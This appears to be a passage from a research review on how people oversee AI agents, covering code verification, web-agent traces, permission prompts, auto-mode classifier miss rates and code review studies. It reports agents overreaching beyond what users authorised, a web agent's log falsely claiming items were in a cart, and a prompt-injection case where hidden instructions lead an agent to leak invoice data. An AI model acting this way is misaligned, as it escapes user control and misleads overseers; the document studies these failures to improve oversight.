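Confidence also seems a poor guide outside the laboratory. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts by researchers who had used AI for a programming task in their own work. Of these accounts, 53% described running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation had no reliable connection with the checks they described, but it rose with their confidence in the tool and in themselves.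 The percentages are probably too low, because people may not have written down every check they made, but it appears to be common for researchers to accept code once they have run it and it has worked.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of whether they had caught a silent defect than their ratings of confidence. Participants rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed one. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point higher on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who generally called themselves thorough did not generally check more.

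Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect once it was found, so the gap does not show that another five minutes of review would have caught the missed defects. Successful participants spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake its more careful reviewers for idle ones. Gaze, heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

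More skilled programmers repaired a larger share of their silent defects. The six beginners repaired 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because there were so few beginners and advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience of using AI agents had no detectable relationship with success, so practice at delegating to agents may not give someone the knowledge to judge their work.

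### The short-lived effect of a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants repaired about 40% of silent defects overall, whether the visible failure in that round came before or after the defect. The researchers had expected participants to check more carefully after seeing the agent fail. Participants did seem to catch more silent defects straight after a visible failure, repairing 12 of 24, compared with 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

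This suggests that a single success can restore a reviewer's trust. The evidence is thin, because the 11 cases came from only six people and the 24 from twelve. The difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and it remained after adjusting for task difficulty. For the six people, the silent defect was also always the last task of the round, so tiredness may have contributed.

### How much depends on the defect

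Some silent defects were far easier to catch than others, although participants were about equally confident on all of them.

| Task | What the faulty code did | Repaired | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped members who attended several classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
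| Waiting list | Kept the request listed first instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The overall catch rate of 39% and the pass rates for each stage are averages over these six defects, and another six could have produced very different figures. The finding that most failures came before any revealing evidence is more reliable than the exact percentages, because 34 of 43 is a large majority, but it also comes from a small set of defects.

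The tasks were also unlike most programming work. Each involved a single function with written requirements, whereas a real change can affect many files and depend on requirements that nobody wrote down. That gives a reviewer more places to look and probably makes faults harder to notice. The agent's first version was faulty in four of the six tasks, which should have kept participants more alert than someone whose agent is nearly always right. But nothing serious depended on the results, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

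### Reviewing what a web agent did

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but someone who asks a web agent to compare ticket prices gets an answer and a trace of the agent's steps, and may have to revisit the websites to check them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used the Magentic-UI system in three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

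In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. They could correct its plan and try again, but the final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass.

In the pizza order that went wrong, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log showed three items added to the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped, because the log was false. This was a failure of perception, because the cart was open to view in the browser but the participant was paying attention to the log.

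In the aquarium task, some participants also failed after noticing a problem. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and understood at least part of the problem, remarking that this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust the result anyway.

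Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary for a second study. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A version with citations briefly explained the answer and linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and marked the ones the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would not be bringing guests. Participants reviewed finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct.

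| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification but also took longest, partly because they found it hard to connect it to what the agent had done and went back to the full trace more often. The comparison is weak because participants saw only two wrong answers and one right answer with each design, and each design came with different tasks, so easier tasks could explain the higher score.

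Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's approach seemed sensible. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one explained. But an agent can carry out one step of a reasonable plan badly, and a flowchart that reduces each step to a box leaves out the detail that would reveal the mistake. Some participants also accepted a wrong answer because it came with evidence, without opening all the screenshots.

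### An interface that raised speed and confidence but not accuracy

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most promising features in a new interface. It listed requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the matching text and screenshots in the trace. It showed a green tick if the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

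The researchers report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations so that readers can compare effects on different scales. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula for two separate groups of observations:

*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*SD* × (1 − 3/(4*N* − 9))

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, *SD* is the pooled standard deviation and *N* is the total number of observations. The last factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, but Lakens calls these thresholds arbitrary and recommends explaining what an effect means in practice.

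When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The 41-second difference is about two thirds of the pooled standard deviation of 62 seconds (*g* = −0.65 after the correction, where a negative value means less time). The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no gain in speed. Over all the tasks, including those that participants got wrong, the new interface saved only about 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29).

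Accuracy rose from 73% with the old interface (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% with the new one (37 of 48), with *g* = 0.18 and an interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The published averages imply that the new interface did not help participants catch more errors, since they identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The improvement came from right answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of these with the old interface and none with the new one.

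It did raise average confidence among those who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.64 to 4.82 on a scale from 1 to 7. This is the largest effect in the study (*g* = 0.85), but its size is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers made the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's own reasoning, so if the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside it. Reviewers could find the agent's claims faster but had no more independent evidence of whether they were true. Many also concentrated on what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere, much as the programmers who reran the supplied example had.

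Several features of the study could have hidden a real benefit. The study was small. Participants could search the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would tend to reduce any difference between the two interfaces. They also had a soft limit of five minutes per task, longer than some said they would spend in everyday life.

Better displays improve accuracy when people know what they are looking for. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's steps as a diagram. Twenty participants answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. With the diagram, they got 95% right, compared with 76% with ordinary logs, and took less than half as long. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a similar test with eight people, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

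In both experiments, the researchers chose the question that participants had to answer. A participant asked which step caused a failure knows there was one and can search the trace for it. But someone reviewing a finished answer has to decide what might be wrong before a clearer trace can help them find it, and most of the programmers who missed silent defects had failed at deciding what to look for.

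## Where do people fail when they approve an agent's actions one by one?

In three recent experiments, people allowed between 24% and 86% of the actions they should have refused, depending on the experiment and on how the approval prompt presented the action. They did so even though approving actions one by one seems easier than reviewing a finished piece of work, since each prompt shows one action and needs only a yes or no. Some of them probably never read the prompt. Others read it and thought the action was reasonable, or got a prompt that gave no sign of the danger.

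### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran the largest of these experiments and described it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment and answered permission prompts along the way. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

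The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which an AI classifier replaces the reviewer and allows or blocks each proposed action. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the classifier and the testers disagreed, which is enough to work out the full table of their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
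|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Putting these testers behind the classifier as a second check would have stopped only six more commands. They refused 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. These testers were answering every prompt, so a reviewer who received only the occasional doubtful action might do better.

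Fatigue seems to explain few of the testers' misses. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If they had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did, and still approved about 874. By this estimate, the decline within a session accounts for about 4% of the misses.

Habituation may still explain more than that, because it can build up over months, and testers who had used coding agents before may have arrived with the habit of clicking "Allow". Dangerous prompts were also very rare in the experiment, and people tend to miss rare targets even when they aren't tired. The decline is a little uncertain, because testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

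The experiment cannot show at which stage the testers failed, because Anthropic does not report whether they read or understood the command. The testers also had no project of their own at stake, so a tester might have understood that the command would wipe a folder and approved it because the folder belonged to a test environment. That would be a failure to intervene, or even a sound judgement that nobody would be harmed. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

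### Refusals in everyday use

In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for permission requests as a sign that many users approve them reflexively.

The comparison shows that users are willing to turn the agent down. It is weaker evidence that they are inattentive, because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does. A user may reject a plan because it puts a function in the wrong file, but few people have reason to refuse a command that lists a folder's contents.

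Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, but the 3% refusal rate from everyday use can stand in for that figure. If the testers refused 3% of safe commands, their sensitivity (*d*′) was about 0.8 and their criterion (*c*) about 1.5, which would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and very reluctant to object. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two groups of people, and because some of the refusals in everyday use were presumably justified.

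Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts, so they don't get to review those actions before they run. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and people may prefer manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval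 for sensitive tasks and unfamiliar code.

According to the same documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode. The user gets prompts again after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

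### Where the classifier fails

The 89% applies to commands that look dangerous in themselves. The classifier does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission, which in a human reviewer would be a failure of interpretation. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the change's recorded history.

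*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode's classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests. The benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as cancelling jobs or clearing out old files. In each task, the user's goal is clear, but the request leaves open which targets the agent may touch or how much risk it may take. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

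Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without a check, and agents often got the effect of a deletion by editing a file. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check, and it blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. It therefore blocked authorised actions slightly more often than unauthorised ones, so on these tasks it could not tell them apart.

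Seven months later, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reran the benchmark on newer versions of three products. The checker in Claude Code missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), the one in OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84 (93%), and the one in Qwen Code missed 28 of 35 (80%). Claude Code's miss rate was lower than in April, but it is based on very few actions and is unstable. When the researchers tested the same 24 actions twice more, the checker missed 10 in one test and 16 in the other.

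Yang and colleagues also found that the checkers missed so much because they lacked information about what was permitted. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permitted deleting only that user's own files, but the request did not mention this. After the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 (67%) to 2 of 24 (8%), and the share of authorised actions it wrongly blocked fell from 42% to 2%.

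A person might do better on such requests, because the user knows whose files they meant. The user would still have to notice that the agent was about to delete somebody else's files. Neither study asked people to judge the ambiguous actions, so the wide gap between testers and classifier in Anthropic's experiment may not hold for those actions.

### When people read the prompt and allow the action

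In a smaller experiment in August 2026, participants reviewed actions described in plain language rather than as commands. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people in the United States from outside the software industry, and 113 remained after exclusions. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 served the user's stated goals and 7 were overreach. Each prompt included any sum of money, recipient or personal data involved.

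Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group, of 34 people, answered a prompt for every action. The second, of 44, answered only ten prompts, which included all the overreach, because an AI model had already approved eight harmless actions. The third, of 35, set standing rules before the day began. The table shows how often people in the first and third groups allowed each unrequested action when prompted about it.

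| Unrequested action | Prompt for every action | Prompt under standing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
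| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

People who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They were clearly taking in much of what they read, because they allowed a phone call four times as often as a public post. Someone who clicked "Allow" without reading would allow both equally often.

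The table also shows that at most seven participants in the first group could have been blindly approving everything, because only seven allowed the public post. Those seven would account for no more than 49 of the 96 approvals. The other 47 or more came from people who refused some other unrequested action, which suggests that they were judging each one. The group spent an average of just under eight seconds on each prompt, long enough to read a sentence or two.

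Most of these approvals therefore look like failures of interpretation, specifically of judgement, though some may not be failures at all. Calling the airport costs nothing and might be useful, so a user could reasonably welcome it even though nobody asked for it. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Reading someone's bank transactions "to help with the budget" is harder to defend, but a third of the group allowed it.

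Reducing the number of prompts did not help. One group saw ten prompts instead of 18 because the AI model had already approved the routine actions. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw everything. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this result is weak evidence about a developer who sees hundreds. Participants also had more reason to be suspicious than Anthropic's testers, since seven of the 18 actions were overreach. In both experiments, people's answers had no real consequences.

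### Why standing rules did worse

Participants in the third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, this was 20.1 percentage points less than in the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

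Most of the rules that participants set postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, and the "allow" rules let through 15. The other 199 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

It is less clear why they approved so many. People who distrusted a kind of action could choose "never" and stop getting prompts about it, which left more permissive people to answer the later prompts. This explains at most part of the difference, because the approval rate is still 58% if the 31 automatic blocks count as refusals, well above the 40% in the group without rules. Perhaps setting rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment did not test this. Yan later added some participants to this group without random assignment, but the result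 was similar in the original random sample.

People also overrode their own earlier preferences. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In the group with standing rules, participants were later asked in 56 cases to approve overreach that they had wanted the assistant never to do, and they approved it in 24 of them.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice for anyone who didn't know what the assistant would propose. A ban on spending would also have blocked the airport ride that the task required. A ban on reading private information would have blocked only overreach in this experiment, but participants could not have known that, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

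In the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, people explicitly approved 371 of the 791 overreaching actions (47%) across all three groups. They approved a majority only in the group with standing rules (133 of 245, or 54%), although the researchers' summary of the experiment is that a person explicitly approved most of the overreach.

### When the prompt does not contain the danger

The overreach in Yan's experiment was visible in the prompt, but a harmful action can also look harmless when it comes up for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved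 recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer must know where the file's contents came from to tell that something is wrong.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In three of the study's four groups, the prompt contained progressively more information.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
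|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the shortest prompt and the fullest, so missing evidence caused a good part of the failure with the short prompt. Reviewers still approved a third of unsafe requests with the fullest prompt, although everything they needed was on the screen. In those cases they either didn't notice the evidence or misinterpreted it, and the comprehension scores suggest that misunderstanding was common.

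Reviewers with the fullest prompt were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (*d*′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.6), but they also objected more readily (*c* fell from about 0.75 to 0.35) and took more than twice as long. At 39 seconds each, 50 prompts would take a reviewer over half an hour.

Missing information also appears in reports of real damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, mostly from GitHub, of agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files or could have done so. They identified a problem with the user's review as a cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not show what the command would do.

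An approval prompt can leave out much of what a command will do. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. A user who approves a command to build a program also approves any script that comes with the outside code it uses. Such a script could read the user's login keys, and nothing in the prompt would show it. These are failures of availability, like the "cleanup.sh" prompt in the earlier example.

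The reports can't show how often people overlook a clear warning. The researchers' list of causes has no category for it, and people who click through a clear warning may be less likely to file a complaint than people misled by the prompt. Like the incident reports from aviation and anaesthesia, these reports also leave out the cases where people succeeded.

### Reviewing effects instead of commands

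Zhong and colleagues propose that people review an agent's changes to files instead of each action. Their file system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's real files. When the agent changes or deletes something, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original untouched, while the agent carries on as though the change had happened. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of what the command did to the files, so the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if it finds something unexpected. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them.

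Holding back changes does not help when an agent reads a password, because nobody can undo the read. So when an agent tries to open a sensitive file, YoloFS stops it and asks the user about that file by name. If a build script tries to read the login keys, the user sees a request to read them instead of a harmless-looking build command.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agent left them, but the user could still discard them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

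This addresses availability by showing what a command really did, and intervention by making the damage reversible. Reversibility could help considerably, because 40% of the reports that mentioned recovery described at least some permanent loss. But the three remaining cases depend on the user spotting a plausible-looking change in a list at the end of the session, and the experiments on finished work show that people don't do this reliably.

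### How developers say they answer prompts

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they look mainly at which file the request names. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting, and another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

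These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result. If nearly half of the testers had read every prompt carefully, and a clearly dangerous command had alarmed most of those readers, the refusal rate would have been far higher than 13.6%. The gap may exist partly because the testers were different people and had less to lose. But practitioners may also overestimate how carefully they read, or read carefully only when something catches their attention.

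The survey supports the last possibility. In it, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it requires the reviewer to recognise a risky request at a glance. That is possible when a command plainly deletes a folder, but not when a script with a dull name might delete the same folder.

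A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people may not notice their own attention fading. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Researchers have found the same habituation in clinicians who see frequent computer alerts.

Many respondents also said there were permissions they would never grant an agent, such as access to sensitive data (61.7%) and full administrative control of a machine (56.1%). These limits may hold when the purpose of a request is explicit. But Yan's participants allowed many of the actions they had earlier ruled out, so people's stated limits are weak evidence of what they will refuse.

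### Measuring attention and understanding separately

None of these studies measured both whether people looked at the prompt and whether they understood it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) measured both for the list of permissions that Android then showed before a user installed an app. Its questions were based on a model of warnings in which a person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, care about it and act on it.

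To measure attention, the researchers asked 308 Android users what they had looked at before their most recent download, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions. People often exaggerate their concern for security, so the researchers also watched 24 people install an app on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. Four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but did not look at it, and ten did not know it existed.

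In a survey that tested understanding of permissions, respondents saw three permissions each and were asked what an app could do with them. On average, they got 21% of the questions right, and only 8 of the 302 who answered all three got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, but 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. The wording caused some of the mistakes. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly a third of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card.

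Respondents who said they had looked at permissions got 30.3% of answers right, compared with 18.6% for the others. Since only 17.5% looked, the chance that a user both looked at the list and fully understood a given permission on it was about 5%. If everyone had looked, it would have been about 21%, the average for all respondents. If everyone who looked had understood, it would have been 17.5%. Either improvement alone would have left about four in five users without protection.

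## At which stage do programmers miss defects in code review?

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a shared program, then comments on it, asks for corrections or approves it. Many teams do this on the website GitHub, where the author submits the change as a pull request and the reviewer sees the added and deleted lines file by file.

Checking an agent's changes is similar to ordinary code review, because in both cases the reviewer judges code they did not write, often in the same tool. Researchers have studied code review for longer, and some of their experiments changed only where reviewers looked or what they were looking for. In these experiments, reviewers missed many defects because their attention was elsewhere, and many others because they did not recognise defects they were looking at.

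### Defects in the last file

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether file order affects which defects reviewers find. In the study, 106 people, mostly software developers, reviewed a change of five short files, two of which each contained a planted bug. One bug denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, who should have received 10% according to a comment above the code. The other doubled the shipping charge to the UK because a "break" statement was missing. The researchers named the files so that one bug came first and the other last, and reversed the order for about half of the participants.

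| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Doubled shipping charge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the shipping bug could easily be due to chance, but the difference for the discount bug was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when it was in the last file, which is a 41% drop in probability.

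Moving a file doesn't make its code harder to understand, so the drop is probably a failure of perception. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. But by the last file they may also have been tired, or had too much in mind to understand it well. Even when the file with the discount bug was listed first, 39% of participants missed the bug, so moving it there would have prevented only about four in ten of the misses that occurred when it was last.

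When the researchers asked afterwards, 73% of participants said the position of the discount bug had not affected whether they found it.

Fregnan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines and other differences. This is weaker evidence about missed defects because, as *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out, comments measure how active reviewers are, not how effective they are.

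### Looking at the faulty line without recognising it

In a short program, reviewers soon see most of the code. Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, in *Exploiting Eye Movements for Evaluating Reviewer's Performance in Software Review*, recorded the eye movements of five people reviewing six programs. The reviewers began with a quick overview, which the researchers called a "scan", and then read more closely. They looked at 72.8% of the code in the first 30% of the review, according to Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues (2024) in *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++*. Hauser and colleagues saw the same progression in 34 people who reviewed programs of up to 50 lines, and the more experienced participants found more of the errors. Each program fitted on one screen, so experience probably helped them more with recognising errors than with reaching the right part of the code.

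Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, tracked the gaze of 21 programmers, nearly all of them students, as they investigated reports of real bugs in three large programs. The programmers had up to half an hour to find the line that caused each bug. They identified the exact place in about 18% of attempts. When they failed, they had often looked at the faulty line at least briefly. Those who succeeded tended to return to the line or spend longer on it.

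One of these bugs shows how a programmer can read a faulty line and move on. The line released a record from memory, which is normal. But that record contained the only link to a second one, which the program had not yet released and could no longer reach. To see the problem, the programmer had to know about the second record.

Longer looks may not have caused success, since people may linger on a line because they have begun to suspect it. It is also hard to tell at which stage programmers who looked only briefly failed, as it was for radiologists who glanced at a nodule without reporting it. These programmers also knew that a bug existed and what symptoms it caused, whereas a code reviewer usually knows neither.

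A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that reviewers can look at a defect and fail to understand it. In *Improving Industrial Cybersecurity Training* (2024), Correia, Pinto-Albuquerque and colleagues asked 12 security professionals to find the flaw in each of five pieces of code. All 12 found the SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip database commands into ordinary input. Only two found the code that could write outside the memory set aside for it. Participants looked at those faulty lines for 51 seconds on average, so most had ample time to read them.

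Correia and colleagues attribute the high detection rate for SQL injection to how well professionals know the pattern. In their gaze data, people who missed a flaw spent longer on the faulty lines, on average, than people who found it, but maps of where participants looked suggested the opposite for most of the examples.

### Not looking or not knowing?

Gaze data alone cannot show whether a reviewer who missed a flaw would have recognized it as a flaw. Two experiments addressed this by having people review code either as they normally would or with security in mind.

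In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of whom worked as software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Eighty of them received code with an SQL injection flaw. The other 66 received code that accepted a number without checking it, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. After the review, the researchers told participants that the code had a security flaw, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

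In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 participants reviewed a 160-line code change with two security flaws. The code could write users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers gave 33 participants no special instructions, told 41 to focus on security, and gave the other 76 the same security instruction and a checklist. The checklist made no reliable further difference.

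| Flaw | Found in ordinary review | Found with security in mind | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) | 46% |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) | 13% |
| Passwords in the error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) | 45% |
| MD5 (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 50% |

The 2021 figures follow the same people through both reviews, while the 2022 figures compare separate groups.

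Neither the warning nor the instruction taught anyone how SQL injection works or why MD5 is unsafe. People who found a flaw only with this help must already have known enough to recognise it. So for three of the four flaws, about half of the misses in ordinary review happened because people weren't looking for that kind of problem. One participant in the 2021 experiment explained, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices".

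A second reading alone evidently did little to help the people in the 2021 experiment. The code also contained an ordinary bug, which about half of them found on the first reading and nobody found on the second. In the 2022 experiment, the instruction may also have made people more willing to object, which detection rates alone cannot show.

Lack of knowledge explains some of the remaining misses, but not all. Lack of knowledge or experience was the main reason people gave for missing MD5 when they had security in mind, and for missing SQL injection even after the warning. Someone can see "MD5" without knowing that it signals a problem, which is a failure of interpretation. But people who missed the passwords in the error log most often said they had overlooked the code, and those who missed the unchecked number mostly mentioned inattention or a focus on something else. Eight people mistook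 the ordinary bug for the security flaw.

The unchecked number may have been hard to find because nothing in the code looked suspicious. A reviewer had to think of entering a negative number, just as participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had to think of testing a refund. A general warning that something is wrong does little to help a reviewer think of such a test.

### Understanding the change

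Reviewers need to understand a change before they can judge most defects other than security flaws. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes comprehension as a central challenge of code review. Reviewers often need to know about the surrounding code as well as the changed lines.

Defects that depend on several parts of a program are especially hard to find, according to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021). One reason may be that working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, is limited. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment in which working memory capacity was linked to finding these defects but only weakly linked to finding others.

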